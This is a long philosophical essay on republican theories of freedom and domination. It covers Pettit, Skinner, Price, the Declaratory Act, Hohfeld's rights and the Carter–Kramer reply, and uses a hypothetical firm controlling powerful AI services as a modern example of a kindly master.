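# Benevolent domination and justice in republican theories of freedom

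## Freedom as non-interference and freedom as independence

Republican theories of freedom hold that people are unfree when they live under someone else's unchecked power, however well that person behaves. "Republican" here refers to the political thought of the Roman republic and its later admirers, not to the American party. The standard thought experiment involves a kindly master who never interferes with his slave but legally could. The slave comes and goes, picks her own work and keeps what she earns. Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who did most to revive the theory, and Quentin Skinner, the British historian who traced its past, both hold that she is still unfree.

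The kindly master may come to have a modern counterpart in a generous "AI holder", meaning a person, firm, government or small group that controls AI systems powerful enough to govern other people's lives. Suppose a firm's AI runs a country's payments, health care and policing, and the firm treats everyone well but can change its terms at will (the "provider example"). Does the firm dominate people, in the republican sense of having arbitrary power to interfere with them, whether or not it ever does? And if it gives everyone a fair share of the wealth, which it could withdraw tomorrow, is that justice? The answers depend largely on what freedom is, and two old accounts of freedom give different ones.

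### Open doors

Thomas Hobbes gave freedom as non-interference its starkest form in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that a person is free when nothing external stops her from doing what she has a will to do. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, identifies two restrictions in this definition. First, the obstacle must prevent the action, so a threat takes away no freedom, because someone who hands over her purse at gunpoint could have refused. Second, the obstacle must block something she wants to do, which has the absurd result that a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Hobbes also concluded that people are free wherever the law sets no rule, so a king's subject may be as free as the citizen of a republic.

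Jeremy Bentham, writing in the 1770s, counted coercion as well as physical obstruction as a restraint on liberty. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit points out that if liberty is the absence of restraint and constraint, law itself makes people unfree because it constrains them. A good law can still give them more liberty than it takes away.

The version most familiar today comes from Isaiah Berlin's Oxford lecture of 1958, "Two Concepts of Liberty". Berlin asked how large an area a person has in which to act without interference from others, and compared her options to doors. All of them must be open, including those she will never push. To interfere, on this approach, is intentionally to remove, replace or misrepresent one of a person's options, or credibly to threaten to do so. A person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with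 her choices. Taken at its simplest, freedom as non-interference makes the kindly master's slave free for as long as he leaves her alone. (Berlin's second concept, positive liberty or self-mastery, mostly drops out of the dispute, an omission that Moyn (2025), in *Free From What?*, holds against Skinner.)

### In one's own power

The rival account, which goes back to Roman law, starts with a person's standing rather than her choices. The jurists of the *Digest*, a sixth-century compilation of Roman legal opinion, divided people into the free and the enslaved. Laborde (2025) explains in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency* that slaves were unfree because they were not *sui iuris*, within their own power. They lived at a master's will, and how he behaved made no difference to their status. This criterion does not fully separate slaves from free people, since a grown son whose father was alive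 was not *sui iuris* either, yet the jurists classed him as free. Cicero stated the ideal without the legal detail, defining liberty as "being subject to no master" (quoted in Swan 2003, *Three Concepts of Political Liberty*).

English writers took up the contrast in their disputes with the Stuart kings. Hobbes had argued that the citizens of Lucca, who wrote *Libertas* on their city's turrets, had no more liberty than the sultan's subjects in Constantinople. James Harrington replied in 1656 that even the highest official in Constantinople could lose his life and estate at his lord's will, while the poorest landowner in Lucca could lose them only under the law. Algernon Sidney wrote that a man who serves the best and gentlest master is as much a slave as one who serves the worst. John Locke, answering Robert Filmer's defence of absolute monarchy, described freedom under government as living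 under a settled law and not being subject to another man's arbitrary will.

As Skinner reconstructs the argument in *Liberty as Independence* (2025), whatever a dependent person does, she does by her own will and also by her master's leave, spoken or tacit. Restriction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for unfreedom. A citizen whom the law forbids to park on the pavement is still free, and a slave whom nobody restricts is still unfree. Pettit makes the point with Berlin's metaphor of open doors. Even if all the doors are open, a person walking through them depends on the will of a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at discretion. Skinner calls freedom from such dependence "independence". Pettit calls it "non-domination", a term that, as Skinner observes, the early modern writers rarely used.

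Richard Price, a Welsh Dissenting minister who took the American colonists' side, argued directly that kind treatment does not make people free. In *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776), he wrote that to be free is to be guided by one's own will, and that being guided by another's will is the mark of servitude. A despot's subjects might do much as they liked, but only as an indulgence, thanks to some "accidental mildness in the administration". A year later, in *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* (1777), he applied this to private life, writing that people who have a master are not free, "however equitably and kindly they may be treated". He held that liberty requires security, which people have only when "there exists no power that can take it away".

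Price was less absolute about why this matters. He separated what liberty is from how far it is valuable. On the second question, he conceded that if there were men on whose wisdom and goodness everyone could absolutely depend, they could not have too much power, and the love of liberty itself would send people to them. Here his case against benevolent rule rests on human nature. He thought that no such men exist and that power intoxicates those who hold it. Price's concession is useful to anyone who imagines a reliably good AI holding power, because it suggests that the objection to living at someone's mercy weakens as the holder's goodness becomes more certain. Price also thought it humiliating to look up to "a creature no better than ourselves" as the master of one's fortunes. That humiliation does not depend on abuse, but part of the complaint is still that the ruler is no better than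 the ruled.

John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, replied to Price in *Some Observations on Liberty* (1776) that people who enjoy their life, liberty and goods undisturbed are "free, to all reasonable intents and purposes", and that the colonists had enjoyed all of these. Price and Wesley could have agreed on every fact about daily life in Virginia and still disagreed about whether Virginians were free.

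### The repeal of the Stamp Act

Ten years earlier the colonists had faced much the same question in practice. In March 1765 Parliament passed the Stamp Act to help pay for British soldiers in America. Encyclopedia.com's *The Declaratory Act* lists newspapers, legal documents, dice and playing cards among the taxed items. The colonists boycotted British goods, and in January 1766, according to Milestone Documents' *George Mason*, a group of London merchants petitioned Parliament for repeal. On 18 March George III approved the repeal together with the Declaratory Act, in which Parliament described the colonies as "subordinate unto, and dependent upon" the Crown and itself, and asserted its authority to bind them in all cases whatsoever. The American Battlefield Trust's *Declaratory Act* reproduces the wording.

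In Mounk's interview, Pettit presents the Declaratory Act as a real-life example of the kindly master. He says Parliament repealed the tax while declaring that it still had authority over the colonies, which provoked one of the great complaints of the 1760s. But according to Our American Revolution's *The Declaratory Act*, the measure caused very little concern when news of it reached the colonies along with news of the repeal. Parliament had rejected a proposal to mention taxation explicitly, so readers could decide for themselves whether the Act covered it. Some colonists thought an unused power was nothing to worry about, since Parliament had claimed the same authority over Ireland in 1719 and never used it to tax the Irish.

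George Mason, a Virginia planter, was touchier. A committee of London merchants had urged the colonists not to gloat and to comply with Parliament's laws, and Mason, in *George Mason to the Committee of Merchants in London* (June 1766), parodied them as parents telling a child to give thanks to those "condescending to let you keep what is your own". The demand for gratitude galled him because people owe thanks for gifts, and to thank Parliament for leaving their property alone would concede that Parliament had been entitled to take it. Yet in the same letter Mason accepted Britain's supreme authority over the colonies and asked that a wise legislature use it with "extreme Tenderness & Caution". In 1766, at least, he was still asking for a gentle master. (He was one himself, or thought so: like many colonists who dreaded political slavery, Mason owned slaves.)

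That position became harder to hold after Parliament imposed new duties in 1767. By July 1775, with war under way in Massachusetts, the Continental Congress had stopped asking for tenderness. *A Declaration by the Representatives of the United Colonies of North America* listed the colonists' injuries but called further detail unnecessary, since Parliament had already claimed, in a single statute, the right to bind the colonies in everything. The colonists had chosen none of the men who assumed this power and had no control or influence over them. Those men also had a reason to use it, since any revenue they raised in America would reduce their own taxes.

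The episode is imperfect evidence that people resent an unused power, because most colonists did not much resent this one until Parliament taxed them again. The later quarrel changed their view of the repeal, which had restored their pre-1765 position but on terms that other people could revise whenever they chose.

### How the older idea lost ground

Skinner argues that the American and French revolutions turned respectable British opinion against the idea of freedom as independence. For most of the century after the Revolution of 1688, he says, English-speaking writers broadly agreed that to be free is to live outside anyone's arbitrary power. By the early nineteenth century, the general view was that to be free is simply to be unrestrained. Skinner, as quoted by Moyn, dates the change to a period of less than twenty years, between the late 1770s and the 1790s. Other historians had connected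 it with the rise of commercial society, but Skinner blames "panic about democracy". The revolutionaries claimed that people are free only as equal citizens who govern themselves, and British conservatives needed a way to discredit this claim because it threatened their own state and social order.

Hobbes's definition of freedom had reached English legal theorists decades before Bentham, through the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf and his followers, so Skinner treats Bentham's supposed breakthrough as a late step in a slow process. The definition's political appeal is clear in the work of the theologian William Paley, who in 1785 defined civil liberty as the absence of legal restraint. Laborde quotes Paley's complaint that the older ideal was unattainable and would only "inflame expectations that can never be gratified".

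In *Conflicting ideas of liberty*, a review for Engelsberg Ideas, the historian David Wootton doubts that the two camps were ever so distinct. He grants that the idea of independence existed but says that it hardly ever appears in the strong form Skinner describes, and he cites about a dozen British texts that Skinner leaves out. His best example is Thomas Rutherforth, a clergyman whose lectures were published in the 1750s. Rutherforth defined liberty as the absence of constraint and allowed that an absolute monarch's subjects could have it, provided that the monarch ruled by law and for the good of all, but he added that people could be confident of keeping it only where the community governed itself. Wootton also reports Robin Douglass's objection that Locke used the word "independence" only for people or states in a state of nature, never for citizens.

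Douglass's objection counts more against Skinner's label than against his idea, because Locke clearly wanted citizens to be safe from arbitrary will. Rutherforth is harder to reconcile with Skinner's account because he treated self-government as a safeguard for freedom and not a part of it. This implies that the slave of a kindly master is free now but may not remain so. That position is coherent, and many modern critics of republicanism hold something close to it. If writers of the period moved between the two ideas of freedom as easily as Wootton says, Skinner's claim that one ideology displaced another needs qualifying. Evidence about how common each view was cannot settle whether Rutherforth was right about freedom.

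### Private power, public power and a path across a field

Republicans use *dominium* for domination by private parties, such as husbands or employers, and *imperium* for domination by the state. In Mounk's interview, Pettit gives as one example of private domination the American employer who may dismiss workers at will. He would curb such domination with employment law, trade unions and social insurance. These measures need a state strong enough to discipline employers, but such a state may rule everyone at its own discretion, so the lawmakers need controlling too. The provider example does not fit neatly under either heading, because the firm is a private company but does the work of a government, policing citizens who have no vote on its board.

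In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished legal positions that people commonly lump together as "rights", and four of them help to explain what a well-treated dependant lacks. Suppose that Anna takes a short cut to work across her neighbour's field. If he has told her that she may, she has a permission, so she does no wrong by crossing, but he owes her nothing and can plough up the path. If he has signed a contract to keep the gate unlocked, she has a claim, because he owes her a duty and she can sue him if he breaks it. The neighbour also has a power, which is the ability to change what the two of them may or must do. He can withdraw the permission by telling her so, and if the contract includes a notice clause he can end her claim with a letter. Anna has an immunity only if he lacks that power, for instance because a deed gives her a permanent right of way that neither he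 nor a later owner can cancel.

Her walk to work may be the same in all these cases. The kindly master's slave has permissions, perhaps many. When Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, it released the colonists from a duty to pay but kept its power to impose another. Price's demand that no power be able to take liberty away is, in Hohfeld's terms, a demand for immunity. A generous AI holder could go beyond permissions and give people enforceable claims to income and medical care, but keep the power to change those claims later.

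An immunity also has to hold against the party whose power is at issue. Anna's deed protects her from her neighbour, but a legislature could still extinguish her right of way by statute, so she is safe from *dominium* but not from *imperium*. The deed also does not physically stop the neighbour from padlocking the gate. If he does, Anna needs a court to rule against him and an officer to cut the lock, and she can hope for both because he employs neither of them. In the provider example, no one can count on the police to enforce a right against the firm, because the firm runs the police.

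## What makes a power over others dominating

Unchecked power is common, and most of it looks nothing like slavery. A strong man who passes a weak one in an empty street could knock him down before any police officer arrived. Republicans need a definition of domination that covers the slave owner, and perhaps the firm that runs the police, but not everyone who is strong enough to hurt a passer-by.

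Pettit has been revising his definition of domination for thirty years. He called his ideal of freedom "antipower" in a 1996 article and renamed it non-domination a year later in his book *Republicanism*. The book's definition, which *Are Workers Dominated?* (O'Shea 2019) describes as the best known, has three conditions, and philosophers have since argued about each of them. One person dominates another to the extent that (1) he is able to interfere with her, (2) his power to do so is arbitrary, and (3) it reaches at least some of the choices open to her.

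### Removing, replacing and misrepresenting options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the three forms of interference with a bicycle. Running over the bicycle removes the owner's option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Telling a gullible owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. A credible threat also replaces an option with a worse one, because it attaches a penalty to something she could previously do without one. A landslide may keep her at home just as effectively, but it does not dominate her, because Pettit wants to distinguish what people do to one another from bad luck.

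Offers are harder to classify as interference or non-interference. An offer that a person can refuse gives her one more option and takes nothing away from her. (Pettit adds in a footnote that an offer she cannot refuse reduces her freedom as a penalty would, however welcome it is.) Withholding an offer therefore seems not to be interference either, so an employer who lets a contract lapse has only declined to add an option. Yet Pettit holds that a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine does interfere, because the refusal leaves the sick person worse off than the "received benchmark", the position people in that society would normally expect to be in.

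O'Shea objects that in labour disputes the two sides usually disagree about the benchmark for interference. Workers and bosses dispute whether failing to renew a contract amounts to a sacking, and local culture cannot settle this because people within it hold both opinions. He would drop interference from the definition of domination and ask who has arbitrary power over people's access to the capabilities they need to stand as civic equals.

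The choice between these views matters in the provider example. Suppose the firm starts paying everyone an income it does not owe them. In the first month, stopping the payments would put people back where they were, so by Pettit's benchmark the firm would only be ending an offer. Ten years later, when the payments are normal and people have given up other work, stopping the payments would count as interference. The firm would have come to dominate people partly because they got used to its generosity. That is not absurd, since they are more dependent than before. On O'Shea's account, though, the firm would have dominated people from the first day if they had no other way to get what civic equality requires.

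### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

Pettit has had the most trouble with the word "arbitrary". In 1997 he wrote that interference is not arbitrary if it is "forced to track the interests and ideas of the person suffering the interference". McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, discusses the objection that a benevolent dictator could track everyone's interests while giving nobody a say. The reply is that the dictator is not forced to track them. He does so because he wants to, and nothing would happen to him if he stopped.

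In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit began to speak of "uncontrolled" rather than "arbitrary" interference. "Arbitrary" suggests whim, but a government can persecute a minority methodically, under published rules. He still uses "arbitrary" in its traditional sense. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, meaning an unchecked one, from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to interfere unreasonably. A master who would interfere only for excellent reasons still has unchecked power.

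The 2026 paper also requires the holder to know about the power. Someone unaware that he has the means to interfere cannot use them at will, so Pettit says that strictly he has no power of interference. McBride reads the 1997 book as requiring both parties to know about the power, and each to know that the other knows. Pettit now holds that the person subject to the power need not know about it, so a woman who learns only afterwards that she was in someone's power was unfree at the time, even though she felt no grievance.

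Pettit holds that a power dominates only if its holder is aware of it. He uses this awareness condition to answer critics who say that any crowd of strangers dominates you because its members might combine against you. One critic, Niko Kolodny, replies that people with such power will probably discover it. Pettit agrees, but says this shows only that domination is likely to begin, not that it has begun. This distinction is less reassuring when the holder could easily discover the power. An AI company that avoided investigating whether its system could freeze people's bank accounts would not make its customers freer by doing so.

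### The employer who lets a worker speak

Pettit gives an example that combines the conditions. An employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. During an election, the worker campaigns for the opposition, and the employer does not interfere.

He has not interfered, since he has neither fired her nor threatened to. But he could have replaced the option of speaking with that of speaking and losing her job, and only his own inclination stopped him, as he knows. She therefore spoke by his permission and, in Pettit's terms, enjoyed latitude but not liberty.

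It also matters that the choice concerned speech. The same employer may decide at will which desk she sits at, and Pettit would call that a dominated choice too, but not necessarily one worth protesting about. He considers domination clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. These are the choices that a society treats as important for a good life, that everyone can exercise together, and that the law should secure equally. Someone with unchecked power over such choices dominates the person as well as the choice.

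Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has written with Pettit, wants to keep the emphasis on choices. In *Freedom in the well ordered republic* (2025), Pettit objects that Lovett says too little about free persons. Lovett replies in *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) that, except for rhetorical purposes, it is usually better to talk about free choices than free persons.

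Whether an employer dominates a worker depends more on whether she can leave the job than on whether she agreed to take it. As O'Shea points out, a desperate person who rationally sells himself into slavery for food still acquires a master. Lovett, in *The Well-Ordered Republic*, likewise treats domination as a loss of freedom even when people have consented to it. In 2010 Lovett argued that a person who could easily find an equally good job depends little on her present employer, probably too little for him to dominate her. Pettit allows that employers dominate workers who sign contracts under the "spectre of destitution". The same dismissal clause may therefore give an employer dominating power over a cleaner in a one-company town but almost none over a surgeon whom three hospitals want to hire.

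Employment law further reduces employers' power over workers, though O'Shea doubts that it removes that power. The law usually leaves employers free to set the pace of work and change people's roles. Even where it forbids something, such as unfair dismissal, workers without a union may be too afraid of retaliation to enforce their rights.

### How much protection is enough

A law can penalize firing someone for her opinions but cannot make it impossible, so Pettit needs to say how much protection a free person must have. Under his eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere.

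The test is whether people have reason to fear or defer to someone because of that person's power to interfere, not whether they feel afraid. A timid worker with a secure contract passes even if she trembles in front of the boss, while a defiant worker with no protection fails. A man who defers to a colleague because he wants her to like him has a reason to defer, but it doesn't come from her power to interfere. People can also pass when their wealth is very unequal. In Pettit's example, everyone has a secure right to travel, though only some can afford a private plane. The law doesn't have to provide all the protection. Pettit accepts that social norms and the prospect of ostracism may visibly keep the rich from using some of their powers.

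But whether the worker passes the test depends on what counts as a good reason for fear. The employer may have tolerated every political opinion for thirty years and be certain to do so for thirty more. If her reason for fear depends only on how likely he is to fire her, she then has practically none, and she passes. Pettit's 2026 paper rejects this conclusion by distinguishing two grounds for concern, the probability of interference and the fact that an actual agent has the power to interfere. The second remains a ground for concern however improbable the interference is.

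He adds that this power exists now and is not a remote possibility. The worker is in the power of the man who currently owns the company, while a tyrant who might buy it next year has no such power over her until he does.

The eyeball test is less independent than it looks, because it depends on accepting that a power nobody will use is itself a reason for concern. Someone who accepts this can use the test to measure how much protection people need. But the test cannot show a sceptic that the slave of a reliably kind master is unfree, because the sceptic will say that the slave can look his master in the eye.

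### Rules, interests or control

Pettit, Lovett and other republicans also disagree about what would make the employer's power non-arbitrary. Suppose he writes a staff handbook under which anyone who publicly criticises the government gets two warnings and is then dismissed. He cannot punish political speech in any other way. An independent tribunal enforces the whole handbook, and he cannot change it while current contracts run.

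Lovett departs from the mainstream view of arbitrariness in *What counts as arbitrary power?*. On the alternative he gave in a 2010 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, power dominates when it is not "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals" that everyone concerned knows about. By this standard the employer's power over speech is no longer arbitrary, because the worker now knows exactly what she may say and what will happen if she says more. She may still complain that the rule is unjust, but that is not a complaint about domination. Lovett accepted that even apartheid might cease to be domination, while remaining oppressive, if its officials kept strictly to explicit rules. In 2022 he allowed more broadly that any sort of public constraint on a person's ability to frustrate another's choices might reduce domination.

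This is partly right, because under the handbook the employer no longer decides alone, case by case, whether to punish her, and people who have worked for a capricious boss value that protection. But he wrote the handbook without consulting her and still has discretion over the rules, much as rulers do when they codify their own privileges.

Samuel Arnold and John Harris argued in 2017 that power is non-arbitrary when it must track the interests of the public, meaning what is good for everyone as citizens. They consider this Pettit's earliest and best view. The handbook's gag clause fails this test if it protects the employer's government contracts at the expense of public debate. If a panel of wise judges, whom nobody elected and nobody can remove, had to strike out any clause that harms the public interest, they would strike out the gag, and on this view the employer's power would become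 non-arbitrary.

Lovett objects that Arnold and Harris's account makes the concept of domination redundant, because once we know what the common good is, we can simply complain that a policy fails to serve it. This objection seems too quick, since we would still want to know whether anything forces the powerful to serve the common good. A harder problem is that people disagree about what the common good is. A worker who disagrees with the judges will feel that she has exchanged one master for another.

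Pettit would agree with her. On his later view, the judges' power over speech is uncontrolled, however well they use it, because the people subject to it have no share in directing it. He would want the public to control whoever makes the rules, through elections and ways to challenge decisions. A bare majority vote would not be enough, because a majority could gag a minority, and he requires shared control to protect each person. This gives the worker more than the other two accounts do, but a single voter in a large country controls almost nothing. One could reply that her share of control is fair, but fairness is a moral idea, and Pettit meant his definition to be descriptive.

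A provider that published its rules and let outsiders enforce them could satisfy Lovett without giving anyone a vote. If a reliable outside mechanism also forced the provider's AI to serve the public interest, that should satisfy Arnold and Harris too, but Pettit would still ask who controlled the mechanism.

### Parents and carers

Caring for someone usually means having the power to hurt him. A nurse who would never harm a patient could still infect his wound instead of cleaning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman used cases like this against Pettit in 2008. Pettit had accepted in 1999 that in a state of nature, without laws, caring parents dominate their children just as uncaring ones do. Friedman thought this made ordinary care look suspect, and she proposed that only actual or attempted arbitrary interference dominates. Eva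 Kittay had argued in 1999 that a carer's greater power is domination only if the carer abuses it.

M. Victoria Costa replied in 2013 that requiring interference would wrongly exclude some people who dominate others. A wife may escape her husband's temper through "seduction, ingratiation, [or] avoidance". If she succeeds, he never interferes, and by Friedman's definition he does not dominate her. Republicans can instead deal with the nurse by asking what she can do without risking punishment, not merely what she is physically able to do. On this view, laws against abuse reduce a carer's power even though her physical abilities stay the same. Lovett says that such sanctions make a carer who would do harm "ignorable".

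This works well for a nurse on a busy ward, whose colleagues would notice an injury and whose regulator could end her career. It works less well for a man with advanced dementia whose only carer is a relative at home. He could not report an injury, and even if he could, people might not believe him. His carer may be completely devoted to him and still have much of the power of a master.

Republicans should probably accept that the carer dominates the man she looks after, and add that somebody ought to visit regularly. They can say this without accusing her of anything. Pettit argues that a complaint about domination may be addressed to the state, as the body able to put things right, even if nobody is to blame. This makes the claim much less insulting to carers, though "domination" is still an odd word for caring for someone.

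Pettit's theory fits small children badly. He promises the status of a free person to able-minded adults, and nobody expects small children to look their parents in the eye as equals.

### The selective bully

The American political scientist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but, as everyone knows, beats up only the Black ones. If domination is the capacity to interfere at will, the bully seems to dominate the white children as much as the Black children, which sounds wrong. Shapiro makes the same point with Senator Joseph McCarthy, who had equal power over Americans on the left and the right in the 1950s, though the left had far more reason to fear him.

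Republicans can reply that domination is not the only evil. The bully has all the children in his power, and he also beats some of them because they are Black. The Black children are plainly worse off, but it does not follow that the white children are free of him. They are safe only as long as his prejudices stay as they are. (Dorothea Gädeke would look instead at the social standing that marks some children out as targets.)

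Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. He says it varies with how much the power holder likes interfering, whether his power rests on a lucky opportunity or a lasting advantage, whether he uses it, what kinds of interference it allows, and what obstacles he faces. The bully enjoys hitting Black children and does hit them, and he faces fewer obstacles if the teachers look away. On several counts, then, he dominates those children more.

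This reply conflicts with Pettit's 2012 claim that only external checks, or an internal disability like a deep-seated neurosis, can reduce domination. If it matters how congenial the bully finds hitting people, then a master's gentleness should matter too, at least to how much he dominates. A kindly master who would find it very hard to strike anyone would still dominate his slave, but less than a cruel master does.

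### Cheap domination

The examples of the gentle giant, the nurse and the bully all raise a worry that critics call "cheap domination". If everyone who could take the last café seat before you dominates you, domination is everywhere and there is little point in complaining about it. Friedman adds that people with a gift for persuasion could talk the gullible out of their savings. A state committed to minimising domination would apparently have to address that ability too.

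Pettit's additions to the definition answer much of this objection. Choosing a café seat is not a basic liberty. The giant faces prison if he hits someone, and laws against fraud restrain the charmer. These replies weaken the objection, but they also make the theory depend on lists of basic liberties and judgements about adequate protection, which people will dispute.

Christopher McCammon proposed in 2015 to narrow the kind of power that counts as dominating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is concerned with "impositional" power, which is great enough to warrant confidence that one person's will can simply replace another's. Someone with this power can make refusing worse than complying, even when complying is nearly unbearable. To dominate, the holder must also be free of suitable checks, since a court may properly impose its will on a burglar.

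A slave owner has such power, while the person who takes the last café seat does not. An employer has it over a worker who would lose her home along with her job, but not over one who would soon have another offer. The provider plainly has it, because someone it could cut off from money, medicine and police protection all at once would comply with almost anything.

McCammon's account avoids the trivial cases, but it weakens the link between domination and freedom. On Pettit's broader view, any uncontrolled power over a choice makes that choice less free, whereas on McCammon's a person can lose control over many small choices without being dominated. O'Shea mentions employers who refuse toilet breaks and forbid casual conversation. A worker with savings and good prospects could quit, so her supervisor cannot simply impose his will on her, but while she stays he decides when she may go to the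 toilet. McCammon could answer that her job is bad but her supervisor does not dominate her.

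## Whether a kind master's slave is unfree

A definition of domination does not settle whether domination takes away freedom. Pettit and Skinner think it does, and much of their case rests on the kindly master. The argument is short:

1. The kindly master's slave suffers no interference.
2. She is unfree all the same.
3. If freedom were simply non-interference, anyone who suffered no interference would be free.
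4. So freedom is more than non-interference.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "suffers no interference" can mean either that nobody in fact interferes with the slave or that nobody would interfere with her whatever she chose to do. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) gives the common summary of freedom as non-interference, which uses the first sense. On that summary, a woman whose guards would tackle her at the gate is free to leave so long as she never goes near it, which hardly anyone who defends freedom as non-interference believes. Berlin had already held that freedom requires even the options a person will never choose to be open.

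So premise 3 is false on the first meaning. On the second meaning it is plausible, but premise 1 then describes a very unusual slave, one who could say or do anything without her master interfering. It is also less obvious that such a person is unfree.

### Which combinations of actions are open

Two defenders of freedom as non-interference, the political philosopher Ian Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, developed this reply in separate chapters of a 2008 book on republicanism. They start by distinguishing a particular freedom from a person's overall freedom. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) says that a person is free to do a particular thing if and only if he can do it. A person's overall freedom depends on which things he can do together or one after another.

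A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either one, but not both. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) uses this case to explain Carter and Kramer's term "conjunctively exercisable" liberties, which are the things a person can do in combination. The philosopher Joel Feinberg had earlier compared a person's liberties to railway lines, where a choice at one set of points may lead to a main line with many branches or into a siding.

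A kind master might let his slave, Livia, visit her sister, and might not physically stop her from insulting him. But if he would punish an insult by keeping her at home, she cannot insult him and then visit her sister. Even if she never wants to insult him, or has learned to keep quiet, she cannot perform a combination of actions that a free neighbour can. Kramer concludes that a master whose kindness depends on his slave's good behaviour reduces her freedom even if she never gives him reason to punish her.

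Carter adds that a master who is kind today may be in a worse mood next month, or may sell Livia to someone else. Each course of action therefore counts towards her freedom in proportion to the chance that nobody would stop her if she tried it. If she never insults her master because she knows what would follow, he is very unlikely to punish her, but Carter and Kramer use the high chance that he would punish her if she did insult him.

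Suppose, using invented numbers, that anyone who sets out to see Livia's sister has a 1 per cent chance of meeting a robber who turns her back. Livia's master may also stop her. If he is touchy, the chance that he does so is 2 per cent when she has kept quiet that morning and 60 per cent when she has insulted him. With a milder master, those chances are 1 per cent and 10 per cent. With a nearly saintly one, the chance is one in ten thousand whatever she has said. A free neighbour who insults Livia's master still faces only the 1 per cent chance of meeting the robber.

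| | Chance of getting there after holding her tongue | Chance of getting there after insulting him | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free neighbour | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Livia, touchy master | 97% | 40% | 68% |
| Livia, mild master | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| Livia, near-saintly master | 98.99% | 98.99% | 98.99% |

If *a* is the chance that the master stops her after she holds her tongue and *b* the chance after an insult, the average is 0.99 × (1 − (*a* + *b*)/2). (A real measure would cover far more than two plans. Kramer would also give extra weight to important options, which Carter would not.)

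On this measure, Livia loses almost a third of her freedom under the touchy master, even if she is polite all her life and he never keeps her at home. Carter and Kramer can therefore agree that she is much less free than her neighbour without mentioning domination. But as *a* and *b* approach zero, Livia's average approaches her neighbour's 99 per cent. With the near-saintly master, the gap is a hundredth of a percentage point, yet republicans hold that she is still unfree.

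Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, accept this result but call the case "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". For a slave to be virtually as free as other people, they say, her master must be extremely unlikely to interfere with her in any situation she could bring about. He must also be extremely unlikely to sell her, give her away, or die without arranging her release. Even a 1 per cent chance each year that he will die, go bankrupt or sell her adds up to about a 26 per cent chance over thirty years. A generous firm has the same problem, since its directors and shareholders will change.

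Kramer also thinks the two theories will usually recommend the same policies, because the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. Someone who believes in freedom as non-interference therefore has good reason to abolish slavery rather than trust masters to be kind.

Still, the two sides explain Livia's unfreedom differently. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that on their account interference with the slave is a matter of likelihood and a contingent fact about her circumstances. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether power and unfreedom are the same phenomenon or two that usually occur together, and admits that his earlier criticism of republicans had not made this clear. If they only occur together, one could in principle free Livia by making her master better, whereas on Pettit's view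 she becomes free only when he loses his power.

### When the chance of interference is close to zero

In a 2003 book, Kramer imagined a gentle giant to test whether power alone makes people unfree. In Boccacci's retelling, a giant of superior strength and intelligence is born in a village where she could make everyone obey her. She loathes the idea and moves to distant hills so that she will never meet anyone. The chance that she will ever restrain the villagers is effectively zero. Kramer finds it hard to believe that she makes them unfree, and concludes that only the probable use of power reduces freedom.

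The villagers do seem free, but the giant is not much like a slave owner. She cannot give up her strength, and she has left to make it as irrelevant as she can. Livia's master could free her at any time. Carter and Shnayderman note that the master in their unrealistic case must refuse to do so for reasons known only to himself. Almost any reason one can think of makes interference more likely, since he may want her labour later or enjoy knowing that he could command it. So people who insist that Livia is unfree under a perfectly safe master may not believe that he is perfectly safe. That would help Carter and Kramer, because the probability of interference would then explain the intuition behind premise 2.

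*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* quotes a similar case that the American philosopher Gerald Gaus offered in 2003. A former Soviet general in Ukraine keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order throughout the 1990s, as a hobby. Gaus accepts that he himself was less secure during those years than he thought. But he finds it absurd to say that he was also less free, or that he became freer when a stranger on another continent gave up his missiles.

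Republicans disagree about whether the general makes Americans unfree. For Lovett and McCammon, domination arises only within social relationships, where people have to take account of one another when deciding what to do. Since nobody in America has to consider the general's wishes, he dominates nobody there. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this argument, because people can be in someone's power without realising it, and holds that the general does make people unfree. It concludes that something has gone badly wrong with the institutions that let him keep the missiles. This criticism of arms control in the 1990s is hard to fault, but Gaus can make it in terms of security, and it seems more natural to say that the general put Americans in danger than that he took away their freedom.

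Boccacci takes a smaller example from Boudewijn de Bruin, which involves no missiles and avoids the word "slave". Sue can reach her flat only by lift. In one world, Tania stands in front of the call button but always steps aside when Sue approaches. Tania could easily bar the way, and no law restrains her because the country is in a state of anarchy. In another world, Tania does not exist. Sue can do the same things in both worlds, so her freedom as non-interference is the same in both. Republicans say that she is less free in the world with Tania.

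Most people would prefer the world without Tania, and we need to explain why. In real life, a stranger who stands in front of a lift button in a lawless country is alarming because she may not step aside tomorrow. But in the example we are to assume that Tania always will, which leaves only the fact that Sue needs her permission to get home. Republicans already count that as a loss of freedom, while Carter and Kramer would ask what Sue has lost the ability to do.

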